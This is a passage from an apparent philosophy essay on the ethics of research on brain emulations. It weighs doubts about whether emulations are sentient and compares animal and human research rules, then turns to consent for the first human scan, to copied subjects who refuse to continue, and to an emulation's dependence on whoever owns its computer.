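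He considers the biological theory one of the few viable theories of consciousness, but a very underspecified one, and he does not claim to have shown that it is true. His view gives a laboratory reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious, but not to be sure that it wouldn't be.

### A body with something at stake

In July 2026 the philosopher Gary Comstock offered a different reason for doubt in *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He compares Claude, Anthropic's language model, with cats, dogs, cows and pigs, whose simple minds he describes by five capacities. He grants Claude a unified perspective, a limited span of memory and anticipation, concepts, and causal reasoning, but denies it the fifth capacity, sentience.

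Comstock thinks that pain requires organic material. As far as anyone knows, feelings depend on hormones, neuromodulators and signals from inside a living body. He considers the objection that evolution has produced eyes and wings several times by different routes, so there could be a synthetic route to feeling too. He replies that eyes solve an external problem, getting information about the world, which many mechanisms can do, while pain and hunger solve an internal one. They signal the state of a body that can be injured or destroyed, and they matter to the organism because its survival is at stake. A system with no body to regulate has nothing for such signals to be about. Comstock calls his view "a considered hunch rather than a proof" and leaves open whether feeling can arise by more than one route.

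An emulation is much closer to an animal than Claude is. It would copy the brain circuits that control hunger, heartbeat and temperature, and it would usually run with a simulated body. Suppose the emulated woman has not eaten and her simulated blood sugar falls. This makes her hungry, she eats a simulated meal, and her blood sugar rises. Her hunger carries information about a body and helps regulate it.

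Comstock could reply that the emulation still has nothing to lose, because the staff can reset her blood sugar whenever they like. But the company could give her something to lose by installing a short program that deletes her if her simulated heart stops. It would be very odd if that program gave her the capacity to feel hunger without changing the activity of her emulated brain. Phantom pain is also a problem for his view. People who have lost a leg can feel pain in the missing foot, so pain can hurt without reflecting the state of any existing body part, although the person who feels it is still a living organism.

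A simulated body thus goes a long way towards meeting the demand for something to regulate, but it doesn't meet the demand for organic material, since it is no more organic than a simulated brain. Comstock's hunch and Block's theory require much the same kind of organic material, and neither philosopher has shown that feeling depends on it. Mandelbaum does not regard the body as a deep obstacle, because he thinks anyone able to copy a whole brain could supply it with sensory inputs, movements and some objects to interact with.

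The choice of body also matters. McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that a being's body shapes its preferences and values, and that judgements of its moral status should take this into account. An emulated mouse without simulated whiskers, or an emulated woman whose simulated mouth can't taste, might feel frustrations that the original never felt.

### Acting without an answer

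Bostrom illustrates the danger of acting on such doubts with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears something like knocking inside. The other asks whether it was only the wind. When the first man admits he isn't certain, the other tells him to start fumigating. This is reckless because somebody may die and checking would take almost no effort. Bostrom concludes we should take some precautions for digital minds, especially easy and inexpensive ones.

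The reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. A precaution is worth taking if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the emulation is sentient, H is the harm the precaution would prevent if it is, and C is what the precaution costs. If the epilepsy team would learn just as much by stopping at the first tremor, C is close to zero and even a small p is enough. The exterminators, however, can open the door and look. Researchers have no such way of checking an emulation, and their estimates of p will differ widely.

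Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, sets a threshold that doesn't require an exact probability of sentience. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions against them. It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create a risk of suffering for a candidate without considering which precautions are proportionate. Birch calls a system an "investigation priority" if it falls short of the threshold but further research could plausibly change that, and if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.

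Birch applies these categories to emulations, starting with OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011 to emulate all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. In 2014 its researchers connected an early version to a Lego robot, which stopped moving forward when something stimulated its "nose", although nobody had programmed that response. In his view, even a complete emulation of the worm would not be a sentience candidate, because the worm itself is only an investigation priority. Adult insects, zebrafish and mice are candidates, and a neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of them would be too if it showed the behaviour that led scientists to take the original animal's possible sentience seriously, such as tending a wound or avoiding a place where it was hurt.

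Birch accepts that sentience might depend on processes at a smaller scale than those that produce behaviour, which is close to Mandelbaum's worry. But he says we should not risk assuming that emulations aren't sentient. He wants regulators to treat research on emulated animals much as they treat research on living ones. He fears that people will casually dismiss an emulated mouse because it can't pass any test that relies on language.

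Behaviour is better evidence of feeling in an emulation than in a language model. Language models learn from human writing, so they can describe pain convincingly whether or not they feel any. Birch calls this the gaming problem and thinks it does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals, whose behaviour comes from a copy of the animal's brain. That seems right for a model built entirely from measurements. But modellers have to supply connection strengths that a scan doesn't show, and if they adjust these until the emulated mouse licks its wound, the licking is only weak evidence that the wound hurts.

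People who rely on behaviour can also miss a mind. Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 was left unresponsive for about five months by brain inflammation. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and explained nothing to her. When she could communicate again, she said that the suction through her mouth had been frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. An emulation running without a simulated body would be at least as unable to protest. Sandberg's principle would still protect it, because it depends on what the emulation copies. Birch's condition for animal emulations would not, although he accepts structural evidence elsewhere. He would count lab-grown human brain tissue as a candidate for sentience if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that produced cycles of sleep and waking.

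### The cost of protecting something that feels nothing

Birch thinks that people who wrongly deny sentience tend to do terrible harm, while those who wrongly assume it often do less serious and more controllable harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) are not convinced. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, they point out that people have to decide which error to be cautious about before they can err on the side of caution. For example, someone who mainly fears hurting fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence of pain, but someone who mainly fears restricting people's liberty and harming those who catch and eat fish will wait for stronger evidence.

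Rules that protect emulations could do harm if emulations feel nothing. Epilepsy patients might wait years longer for a drug. A laboratory that gave up its emulated mice might go back to live ones, whose capacity to suffer is hardly in doubt. Where one emulated mouse would replace one live mouse in the same procedure, uncertainty about the emulation's sentience is a reason to use the emulation. Sandberg foresaw another problem with his own principle. As BioEdge quotes him, a ban on switching emulations off could leave many emulation "patients" that need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. If none of them is conscious, the money and computing power spent on them would help nobody.

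Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that deciding whether false positives or false negatives are worse requires knowing how often each occurs and how bad it is, which depends on unsettled science. They do not conclude that false positives are worse. Their criticism is fair, but it weakens Birch's general claim more than his practical advice. He does not consider a precaution proportionate if another acceptable one would reduce the risk enough and do less harm. For most experiments, that favours changing the procedure, such as by using lower doses, earlier stopping points or virtual painkillers, over banning the experiment.

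### Which rules would a possible subject fall under?

An emulated mouse and an emulated woman could both be sentience candidates, and Birch holds that we have a duty to avoid causing such candidates gratuitous suffering. Animal-care committees already enforce a similar duty. Human origin does not automatically change this. If laboratory-grown human brain tissue became a sentience candidate, Birch would want any permitted research on it to undergo ethical review and a harm-benefit analysis modelled on the rules for animals. Unlike the tissue, however, the emulated woman could refuse to take part in a study.

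Sandberg's principle assigns each emulation to the system of rules that governs its original, so the emulated mouse falls under the animal rules and the emulated woman under the human ones. The principle adopts the law's line between living animals and living people but provides no independent reason for drawing it there.

The two systems also treat doubt about sentience differently. A committee that gives an emulated mouse a one-in-five chance of being sentient can count its possible pain at a fifth of the usual weight in a harm-benefit test. It cannot scale consent in the same way, because the emulated woman either has the right to refuse or does not. For patients like Bainbridge, Birch wants doctors to assume that they may well have experiences and to consider their best interests as fully as possible. He does not recommend discounting their possible pain by the odds that they are sentient.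 A committee that gives the emulated woman the same one-in-five chance must still decide whether to discount her possible pain, as it might a mouse's, or to protect her as fully as a patient who cannot respond.

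## Should there be separate rules for human and animal subjects at all?

The committee faces that choice only because research ethics has separate rules for people and animals. People usually defend this separation by arguing that nobody may use a person for others' benefit without her consent, while researchers may weigh an animal's interests against everyone else's.

### Persons and totals

Nozick described this arrangement as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under it, what he called side constraints limit what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. No such constraints protect animals, so one may sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to people or other animals exceeds its loss.

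Nozick did not fully accept the formula, because he doubted that utilitarianism was sufficient even for animals. If only total happiness counts, it is hard to explain what is wrong with killing someone and immediately creating an equally happy replacement. He also considered beings who stand as far above people as people think they stand above animals. By the same reasoning, those beings might be entitled to sacrifice people. Emulation makes both puzzles less hypothetical, since exact replacements would be easy to make and emulated minds might think much faster than ours.

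The formula also needs some fact about people that explains why constraints protect them and not animals. According to Arnason, the difference in treatment is justified only if animals have a lower moral status, meaning that their interests count for less and can't set limits that override the weighing of harms and benefits. He notes that most people would save a child from a fire before a dog, but he doesn't think such attitudes are enough to justify the lower status. The fire example is also a weak guide to research, because a parent may rescue her own child before a stranger's without gaining any right to experiment on the stranger's child.

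### Humans who cannot consent

People's protection doesn't rest on the obvious candidate for that fact, the ability to reason about one's own life and make choices. The rules are stricter for human beings who lack this ability, such as newborns and people with advanced dementia. A healthy adult may volunteer for a drug trial that will probably make him ill, but Arnason reports that studies on subjects who can't give informed consent are commonly required to pose no more than minimal risk, often defined as the risks of daily life.

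American rules for children are slightly more flexible. A study that offers the child no benefit may go a little above minimal risk if it concerns a condition the child has. Anything riskier has to go to the federal government, which can convene a panel of experts. Wendler (2014) explains the worry behind such rules in *Should protections for research with humans who cannot consent apply to research with nonhuman primates?* Research that offers its subjects no compensating benefit can exploit them for the sake of others, and the concern is especially acute when they cannot consent.

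Macaques, like some human subjects, can't consent to research, but in their case the inability removes a protection. In *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020), Tom Beauchamp, who helped draft the Belmont Report, and the philosopher David DeGrazia write that harming subjects who cannot consent, in research not meant to treat them, would be "a paradigm of unethical research when human subjects are concerned" (quoted in Walker 2020, *Can We Do without Respect and Justice in Animal Research Ethics*).

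The argument from marginal cases challenges any defense of separate rules based on mental ability. Whatever ability the defender picks, some humans lack it, and some animals have as much of it as those humans do. The defender must therefore extend the strict protections to those animals, withdraw them from those humans, or find a relevant difference other than ability. One candidate is potential, since a newborn will normally grow up to reason, but a dying newborn won't. Another is past wishes about one's own treatment, which a man with dementia once had, but someone with a profound disability from birth may never have formed any. A third is the suffering of relatives, since most such people have families, but orphans have the same protection as other children.

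All these people are members of the human species, but it is hard to say why that should matter. Schwitzgebel and Garza would reject species membership as a reason in itself, because their argument for the rights of artificial minds allows only psychological and social differences to count.

One could avoid the problem by banning all research on subjects who can't consent, whatever their species. Arnason thinks the purpose of consent doesn't support such a ban. If consent is meant to respect autonomy, most animals have none to respect. If it is meant to protect the subject's interests, researchers can look for other ways to protect them. This second answer leaves open how strong the other protections must be, and children get far stronger protection than monkeys.

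### A Belmont Report for animals

In *A Belmont Report for Animals?*, Ferdowsian and colleagues (2020) assume that animals' interests deserve about the same weight as similar human interests, a view that defenders of separate rules resist. They then work out what the three Belmont principles would require.

The proposal begins with respect for persons. Animals can't give informed consent, but many can dissent. In work on children, sustained dissent requires three abilities: to feel pain or distress, to anticipate it, and to express a preference that it stop or not begin. Many animals have all three. But a committee couldn't assume that a quiet animal is willing, because captive animals, like frightened children, may suppress their behaviour in front of whoever has power over them. The proposal therefore rules out punishment, coercion, restraint and confinement, and requires that the animal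 have real alternatives. The animal must also have a surrogate who understands its individual needs and has no stake in the study. If nobody qualifies, the cautious course is to leave the animal out.

Under beneficence, the human rules require researchers to minimise harm and also require the remaining risk to be reasonable given the benefits. Ferdowsian and colleagues argue that American animal-care committees mostly enforce only the first requirement. Funders judge a project's value and committees reduce its harms, which can leave nobody comparing the two directly. Their example is chimpanzee research. Committees had reviewed the protocols and followed the rules, but an Institute of Medicine panel then examined the whole field and found, in a 2011 report, that most of the research was unnecessary. In 2015, NIH announced that it would no longer support biomedical research on chimpanzees.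 Ferdowsian and colleagues think a full assessment would also count harms that committees rarely consider, such as transport, separation from parents and siblings, lifelong captivity and being killed.

The principle of justice forbids choosing subjects because they are easy to get and easy to control, but laboratories use animals largely for those reasons. Animals also carry the burdens of research while people receive most of the benefits. Ferdowsian and colleagues single out animals that laboratories breed with a genetic disease to study it, because people have created the vulnerability they then exploit. They conclude that the permitted risk for animals should be as low as it is for children, or lower, because people understand what a child needs better than what a mouse needs.

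This would end most current animal experiments but not all research. A veterinarian who diagnoses cancer in a pet dog could offer to enroll the dog in a trial of a new treatment. The dog would live at home, might benefit from the treatment, and would leave the trial if it resisted or its owner withdrew permission. Scientists could also observe wild animals without interfering, use tissue banks, and recruit more human volunteers who can consent.

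Aguilera and Wendler replied in the same journal with *Should the Belmont Report Be Extended to Animal Research* (2019). They take a description such as "impaired" to mean that something cannot function according to a relevant standard. This matters because the Belmont Report gives special protection to people with diminished autonomy. A man in a coma falls short of a standard for human beings, while a healthy mouse that can't understand a consent form is doing as well as any mouse could. On this reading, the fact that neither can consent isn't enough to class mice with comatose patients.

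That seems right about the word, but it doesn't answer the comparison with infants. A healthy newborn isn't impaired by the standard for newborns, yet it gets the strict protection, presumably because it can't look after its own interests. The same is true of a caged mouse. A defender of separate rules could measure the newborn against the adult it will become, but that brings back the argument from potential, which doesn't cover infants who lack that potential.

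Aguilera and Wendler also describe animals' interests in terms of experiential welfare, meaning how good or bad an animal's life feels to it. On this view, whether captivity does serious harm depends on the species. They suggest that great apes and dolphins may be sophisticated enough that even comfortable captivity frustrates some of their desires. If mice are not that sophisticated, a ban on confining them would do little for a mouse that already has a warm nest and company. This is a problem for Ferdowsian and colleagues, who treat confinement as a significant risk in itself.

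### How to experiment, and whether to

A more modest reform would keep a separate system for animals but improve it. The case for this reform starts from the complaint that the Three Rs cover how to experiment on animals but not whether to. NC3Rs, the British national centre set up to promote them, concedes that a project can fully apply all three and still be one that nobody should carry out. *An Ethical Framework for the Use of Horses in Competitive Sport* extends the criticism to animal-welfare frameworks in general. For example, a racecourse can improve its fences and track surface without anyone considering whether horses should race.

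Russell and Burch offered the Three Rs as a technique for reducing distress. Louis-Maerten and colleagues object that people now use the principles mainly to justify animal experiments morally, together with procedures such as harm-benefit analysis. They report that critics suspect the Three Rs are popular partly because they are vague enough for people who disagree about animals to endorse. They also cite the charge of "whitewashing", in which an institution advertises the Three Rs to persuade the public that its experiments are ethical.

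Adding a statement of purpose doesn't help much if the purpose is too easy to satisfy. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* summarises principles from Tannenbaum under which animal research is justified if it aims to cure human disease or relieve suffering, and causes no more pain than its scientific objectives require. As summarised, these principles would allow an experiment that caused a great deal of pain to answer a minor question about a human disease, if the question couldn't be answered with less.

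Beauchamp and DeGrazia's six principles close that gap. The first three concern social benefit:

1. No alternative method can produce the benefit.
2. The expected benefits exceed the expected costs and risks to people.
3. The benefit is valuable enough to justify the harm to the animals.

The other three concern the animals' welfare:

4. The animals suffer no unnecessary harm.
5. Researchers meet the animals' basic needs, unless the experiment unavoidably and justifiably prevents it.
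6. There is an upper limit to the harm.

Under a pure harm-benefit test, a large enough benefit justifies any amount of suffering. A firm upper limit on suffering works more like one of Nozick's side constraints, because it rules out some treatment of a mouse however valuable the result might be. European law already has a version, which Arnason describes as a limit on severe and prolonged pain or distress. Even with such a limit, the animal rules fall well short of the human ones, since an experimenter may still harm an animal for the benefit of others if the harm stays below the limit. The six principles also have no counterpart to Belmont's respect for persons or its fair selection of subjects, the two things that Walker's title mentions.

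The list of basic needs is detailed enough for a committee to use. It covers nutritious food, clean water, safe shelter, rest, exercise, stimulation, veterinary care, room to move, freedom from disease and from significant pain and distress, and, for social species, compatible companions. Beauchamp and DeGrazia consider it controversial whether animals also have a basic need to avoid premature death. An emulated mouse kept alone in an empty simulated box would lack several of the listed needs before any experiment began.

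Savulescu, in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, considers the six principles perhaps the most constructive advance in the ethics of animal experimentation in fifty years. He thinks the difficulty lies in weighing benefits against harms, because committees can exaggerate the benefit to people or underestimate the harm to animals. To correct for this, he proposes a reincarnation test, in which people choose the rules without knowing whether they will return after death as a person who could benefit from medical research or as an animal in the laboratory. He would choose the six principles, together with a decent minimum of life for each animal. For a research animal comparable to a chicken, this might mean varied food, a suitable group, room for natural behaviour and living to sexual maturity. He would allow a painless earlier death for especially important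 research if the animal has little self-consciousness, but not for a great ape.

Nobis, in *Review of Tom L. Beauchamp and David DeGrazia*, agrees that the six principles improve on the Three Rs, which don't require benefits, a comparison of benefits with harms, or hard limits. But he doubts that the principles are philosophically sound or will be useful to people engaged in animal research. Such principles are attractive partly because they don't depend on settling the dispute about moral status. DeGrazia and Sebo, in *Necessary Conditions for Morally Responsible Animal Research*, defend a shorter set of conditions, including an expectation of sufficient net benefit, that they believe both sides of that dispute can accept. The conditions are meant to hold even if humans have higher moral status than animals.

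### One set of rules

In *The Three Pillars of Ethical Research with Nonhuman Primates*, Johnson, Fenton and Jensvold (2024) want to bring the rules for nonhuman primates into line with those for humans. The first pillar, harmonisation, means modelling the rules for primates on those for similarly vulnerable human beings, especially children and prisoners. The second, replacement, means moving to methods relevant to humans without shifting the burden onto other animals. The third, justice, concerns how researchers select and use all their subjects. Johnson and Fenton also worked on the Belmont proposal, and the book is a collaboration with the National Anti-Vivisection Society, which campaigns against animal experiments.

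Johnson and colleagues start from the history of the split. As governments protected human subjects more strictly after the Second World War, some began to require animal experiments before trials on people, so much of the improvement for people relied on harming animals. American laboratories used an estimated 75,000 nonhuman primates in 2018 and about as many in 2019. When the United States stopped funding biomedical research on chimpanzees, the director of NIH called them "very special animals" and said that research on other primates would continue. Johnson and colleagues find no strong argument that other primates lack the relevant capacities. They don't think primates deserve more protection than other animals, but they focus on primates because harmful research on them is growing.

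The two human models, protections for children and protections for prisoners, address different problems. A child may not understand the study, while a prisoner understands it but isn't free to leave. A laboratory monkey can neither understand the study nor leave it. An emulated adult would resemble the prisoner, since the laboratory controls everything she sees and does, while an emulated mouse would resemble the monkey.

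Sebo (2023), in *Integrating Human and Nonhuman Research Ethics*, goes further, arguing for a single moral framework that covers all subjects. He sees an unacceptable double standard in requiring researchers to treat human subjects with respect, compassion and justice while the standards for animals amount to a half-hearted aspiration to the Three Rs. He also thinks this double standard creates pseudo-problems, such as how to treat chimeras, creatures with both human and animal cells. Under separate rules, somebody has to decide whether a pig with some human neurons counts as a pig, but a committee using a single framework could skip that question and consider what the creature can feel and want.

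*Respect for all subjects of science*, a 2018 conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion from two kinds of study that don't fit the present division. It compares trials on pets with trials on children, because an owner gives permission and brings the animal to appointments. It also compares early safety trials on healthy, paid volunteers with conventional animal research, because the volunteers usually live in a closed facility where staff control their food and exercise. The pet needs someone to consent on its behalf, and the volunteer needs someone to look after his daily welfare. On this approach, protections depend partly on how a study is organised. An emulated adult would need protections for both consent and welfare, because she can refuse and because she lives inside the laboratory's computer.

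Common rules for humans and animals could still be strict or lenient. Ferdowsian and colleagues would give animals at least as much protection as children have. Savulescu applies the same reasoning to people and animals, but he is willing to question the prohibitions on what may be done to people. He imagines an epidemic that leaves everyone unconscious and kills five people in six. The sixth recovers, but doctors could drain that person's blood while he is unconscious, killing him, and use his antibodies to save the other five. Nobody knows in advance who will be immune, so taking the blood raises each person's chance of surviving from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. Savulescu would choose to take the blood, and thinks Kantians could accept that policy too.

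His case shows that everybody can have reason to waive a rule against killing one person for others. But it offers little support for the epilepsy study. Everyone in the epidemic has the same chance of being saved by the policy and agrees to it, at least hypothetically, before knowing their role. The emulated woman already knows her role, and she will never need the drug. A critic of integration could still reasonably worry that, under one set of rules, committees used to trading off animals' interests would start trading off people's.

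### Three emulations

These proposals concern living subjects, but each has consequences for emulations. Three examples, all assumed to be sentient, illustrate this. The first is the emulated woman from the epilepsy study, and the second is an ordinary emulated mouse. The third, made from a man's brain scan that lost much of its data, has roughly the same abilities as the mouse. It can feel pain and fear and learn which corner of a simulated room is safe, but it has no language and no idea of itself as someone with a past or a future.

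| View | Emulated woman | Emulated mouse | Damaged human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules follow species of origin | Consent required | Harm-benefit test and Three Rs | Human rules for someone who cannot consent: minimal risk and a representative |
| Rules follow present capacities | Consent required | Harm-benefit test and Three Rs | The same as for the mouse |
| Ferdowsian and colleagues | Consent required | Protection at least as strict as a child's | Protection at least as strict as a child's |
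| Aguilera and Wendler | Consent required | Its experiences count, but it is not an impaired person | Depends on whether a human standard applies to it |
| Beauchamp and DeGrazia | Human rules | The six principles, with an upper limit to harm | Unclear, because the principles are for animal research |
| Johnson and colleagues | Human rules, with special care because she is captive | No direct answer, but their reasoning extends beyond primates | Rules modelled on those for children and prisoners |
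| Sebo | One framework; her ability to refuse matters | The same framework, applied to a mouse's interests | The same framework; human origin settles nothing by itself |

Nobody on this list would allow the epilepsy study on the woman without her agreement. They disagree about how much protection the mouse deserves as an animal, but they would disagree in the same way about a living mouse. Species of origin and present capacities first give different answers for the damaged emulation. A rule based on origin would forbid a painful drug trial on it, while a rule based on capacities would let a committee approve the trial on the same terms as for the mouse.

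The argument for basing the rules on capacities is that if two emulations feel the same pain and can do the same things, it's hard to see why the species of the scanned brain should affect how they are treated. A biological man with the same injury is a living member of the human species, but the emulation is not a living organism. Even someone who believes that species membership matters in itself therefore has to explain why an emulation should inherit it from the scanned brain.

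Some of the reasons for protecting injured people also apply to the emulation. The man who was scanned may have left instructions about his scan, and his widow may care a great deal about what a laboratory does with it. The emulation can also be considered impaired, but only if it should be compared with the man's brain rather than with whatever the corrupted file allows. If an intact scan survives and engineers could restore the missing parts, the emulation also has something like a child's potential, which the mouse lacks. But these reasons depend on the particular emulation, and none would apply to one made from a damaged scan of an unknown man with no relatives, instructions or backup.

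A more practical objection to going by capacities alone is that a company that wanted human data without human consent could remove an emulation's language and self-awareness before the trial, then apply the animal rules to what was left. Savulescu discusses a relevant distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Deafening an existing child makes that child worse off, but choosing an embryo with an unavoidable mutation for deafness doesn't, because that child could not have existed without it. Many philosophers think the second act is less wrong. Removing abilities from a running emulation is like deafening the child, while running an emulation whose only available scan was already corrupted is closer to choosing the embryo. If the company edits an intact scan before running it, it is unclear whether it has injured someone or created someone else. Rules based on origin as well as capacities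 would remove the company's incentive to impair emulations to avoid the human rules.

Classifying emulations only by origin can also cause harm. If engineers enlarged an emulated mouse's memory and added language until it could discuss the protocol with the people running it, a rule based only on origin would still class it as an animal. A committee could then approve the experiment even after the mouse had refused and explained why.

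## Can an emulated person consent to research?

In research ethics, a subject's agreement or refusal counts for much only if the subject understands the choice and is free to make it. An emulated adult could probably understand a consent form as well as her original could. Her freedom is much more doubtful, because the people asking for her consent may own the computer she runs on. She also can't consent in advance to the scan or to being started, because someone has to do both before anyone can ask her.

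### The first human scan

The first emulation of a human brain would be a first-in-human trial. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) requires medical research on people to rest on adequate laboratory work and, as appropriate, animal experiments. Researchers would therefore probably have to emulate small pieces of brain tissue first, then the brains of mice and perhaps monkeys, and check each emulation against its living original.

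Experiments on emulated animals would catch gross failures, such as constant seizures. They would miss much of what a human volunteer would want to know, because an emulated monkey can't report that its thoughts keep breaking off or that its ears never stop ringing. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and then tries a human being. Its engineers build Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of eager volunteers, rather than from one brain, and adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of somebody dreaming or psychotic. The volunteers agreed to be scanned, but Emma is the one who goes through this. An emulation of a single brain might need far less adjustment, but it would still need some, because a scan doesn't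 record the strengths of the connections between neurons.

In a 2006 drug trial in London, six men received a new antibody called TGN1412 in a single morning, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. In first trials, investigators now often treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. An emulation team could go further by running a single copy for one second, pausing it, and checking the recorded activity for signs of seizure or panic before continuing. The team would still have to plan for failure. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he also worried that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes.

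The greater obstacle is that preparing the brain for scanning kills the person. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) favours pumping a chemical fixative, glutaraldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels. Live Science likens creating a human emulation to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "success". A review board could not approve this for a living volunteer, because researchers may not plan a study they expect to kill the subject.

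Agreeing to be scanned after a natural death is much like donating one's body to science. But brain tissue begins to deteriorate within minutes of the blood stopping, so the team will want to be at the bedside with its pumps ready. Where assisted dying is legal, a patient might first qualify for it and then offer her brain. Under Canadian guidance on organ donation after assisted death, doctors should keep the decision to die separate from the decision to donate, and a review board could require the same for brain scans.

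The board would also have to monitor what the team promises. Feygin and colleagues describe the benefit to the first volunteer as a form of immortality. Few inducements could be stronger for someone with weeks to live, and no consent form can settle whether she would survive as the emulation.

Feygin and colleagues also propose criteria for the volunteer. The person should be between 21 and 65, with no significant brain injury, no dementia, no diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and no conviction for a violent crime. Members of the research team and their relatives are ineligible because they might feel obliged to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA for a similar reason. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, partly so that anyone with doubts could drop out in time.

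The proposal includes lifelong support for the donor, which makes sense only if the donor survives the scan. If the scan is fatal, very few people qualify, because a volunteer would have to meet all the criteria and also be dying of something that spares the brain, such as certain cancers.

### Does the original's consent bind the emulation?

Suppose such a volunteer signs a form allowing a hospital to scan her brain, start an emulation and give it an experimental epilepsy drug for a month. She dies, and the emulation wakes up remembering that she signed.

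The team has reason to ask again even if it expects the emulation to agree. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. If that prediction is right, the team loses nothing by asking. The prediction also concerns enthusiasm for being emulated, which the volunteer may have felt strongly without caring much about epilepsy drugs.

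The closest existing practice is the advance research directive, in which a person who can still make decisions records her wishes about studies she might join after losing that ability. According to *Advance research directives*, the idea of consenting in advance dates from the 1980s and was aimed particularly at dementia research. Directives remain rare. *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals with mild cognitive impairment* cites an American study in which only 11 per cent of adult inpatients at the NIH Clinical Center had completed one, although nearly half the participants were open to minimal-risk research that offered no benefit.

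Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015), in *Beyond competence*, defend directives with the case of Mr Jansen, who has dementia and whose wife must decide whether he will join a trial. Relatives often guess wrongly what a patient would have wanted, and studies that can't help the patient are usually limited to minimal risk. A directive would let Mr Jansen accept greater risks in advance. Jongsma and van de Vathorst argue that the passage of time does not cancel such a decision, any more than it cancels a mortgage. If he no longer expresses the preference, he has forgotten it rather than renounced it.

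*Practical and Ethical Aspects of Advance Research Directives* reports a common objection that the person's will may have changed by the time the research takes place. Rebecca Dresser doubts that a competent person can foresee what a study will be like for someone with dementia. Jongsma and van de Vathorst reply that people often make valid decisions without accurate foresight, as when a young man gets a tattoo without knowing whether he will like it at 65. That comparison is less reassuring if Mr Jansen pushes the needle away every morning and can't understand why strangers keep bringing it.

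Even if Jongsma and van de Vathorst are right about dementia, their argument gives the hospital no authority over a competent emulation. They hold that a past decision remains binding as long as the person has not changed or renounced it. Mr Jansen can no longer do either, but the emulated woman can do both on her first day. If she is the same person as the volunteer, she may change her mind, as any research participant may, and if she is somebody else, she never consented. Her refusal is valid in both cases, so a review board does not have to choose between theories of personal identity.

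The original's instructions are still the best available authority for an emulation's first few minutes, because nobody can ask an emulation for permission to start it. They can also guide a representative if the emulation is too confused to decide. But Jongsma and van de Vathorst accept that a directive loses authority if it rests on poor information. Doctors can describe dementia to someone who is about to sign a directive because they have seen it in millions of patients, but nobody could tell the first volunteer what it is like to be an emulation.

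### Ten copies and one refusal

Suppose an emulated woman agrees to a trial of a low dose of a drug. The research team then pauses her and starts ten copies, all of whom remember agreeing, and gives five the drug and five a placebo.

The woman's agreement arguably covers all her emulations at the moment they start. They have the same reasons she had, and would probably all give the same answer if the team asked each of them in the same circumstances. But the team must have told her that five people with her memories would certainly get the drug. A form that mentioned only a one-in-two chance of getting it, the chance an ordinary volunteer accepts, would mislead her.

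Her agreement also starts to go out of date as soon as the copies wake up, because each learns that she is a copy, that nine others exist, and that all ten may have a claim to the life she expected to return to. The team should ask each copy for consent again, which would take about a minute.

Suppose ten copies of one person are in a dosing study, and after an hour copy seven wants to stop. She may leave, like any participant. Each copy decides only for herself, so the other nine can't overrule her. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports that some supporters of emulation believe any branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be death. Copy seven's refusal should be respected even if one doesn't accept that view, because only she will feel her nausea if the dosing continues.

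Copy seven lives on the laboratory's computer, so leaving the study is harder for her than for a human volunteer, who can go home. If leaving meant deletion, few copies would dare to refuse to continue. The team should therefore stop the drug, keep her running in decent conditions and discuss with her what happens next.

Copy seven's right to withdraw should also cover any file that could restart her. American guidance generally lets researchers keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew, which is reasonable for blood-pressure readings. But if the team saved her complete state every ten minutes, it can restart her from 9:50, before she refused, and try again. She should decide whether the team erases those files or keeps them for her.

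The refusal also matters for the other nine copies. All ten had exactly the same values an hour ago, so one copy's withdrawal reveals more about the rest than it would in an ordinary trial, where participants have different bodies and tastes. If copy seven received the drug and found the nausea unbearable, the other four on the drug may be close to the same point. If she received the placebo and left because nobody would tell her what happens after the trial, that reason could persuade any of the others. The Common Rule provides for telling participants, where appropriate, about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Copy seven's reasons seem to qualify, so the team should pause the dosing, share her reasons if she agrees, and ask the others again whether they want to continue. It should do the same for any copy it starts from the nine o'clock file to replace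 her.

### Depending on the host

The right to leave is worth little to a copy who is afraid to use it. Chomanski explains the danger with a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if and only if three conditions hold:

1. B lacks something that she needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Suppose a company owns the computer that runs an emulated woman. She needs processor time to experience anything. She also needs a tolerable simulated body, companionship, and a memory that nobody tampers with. If she can run only on the company's machines, only the company can supply these things. If no law or contract obliges the company to keep her running, it can stop at any time.

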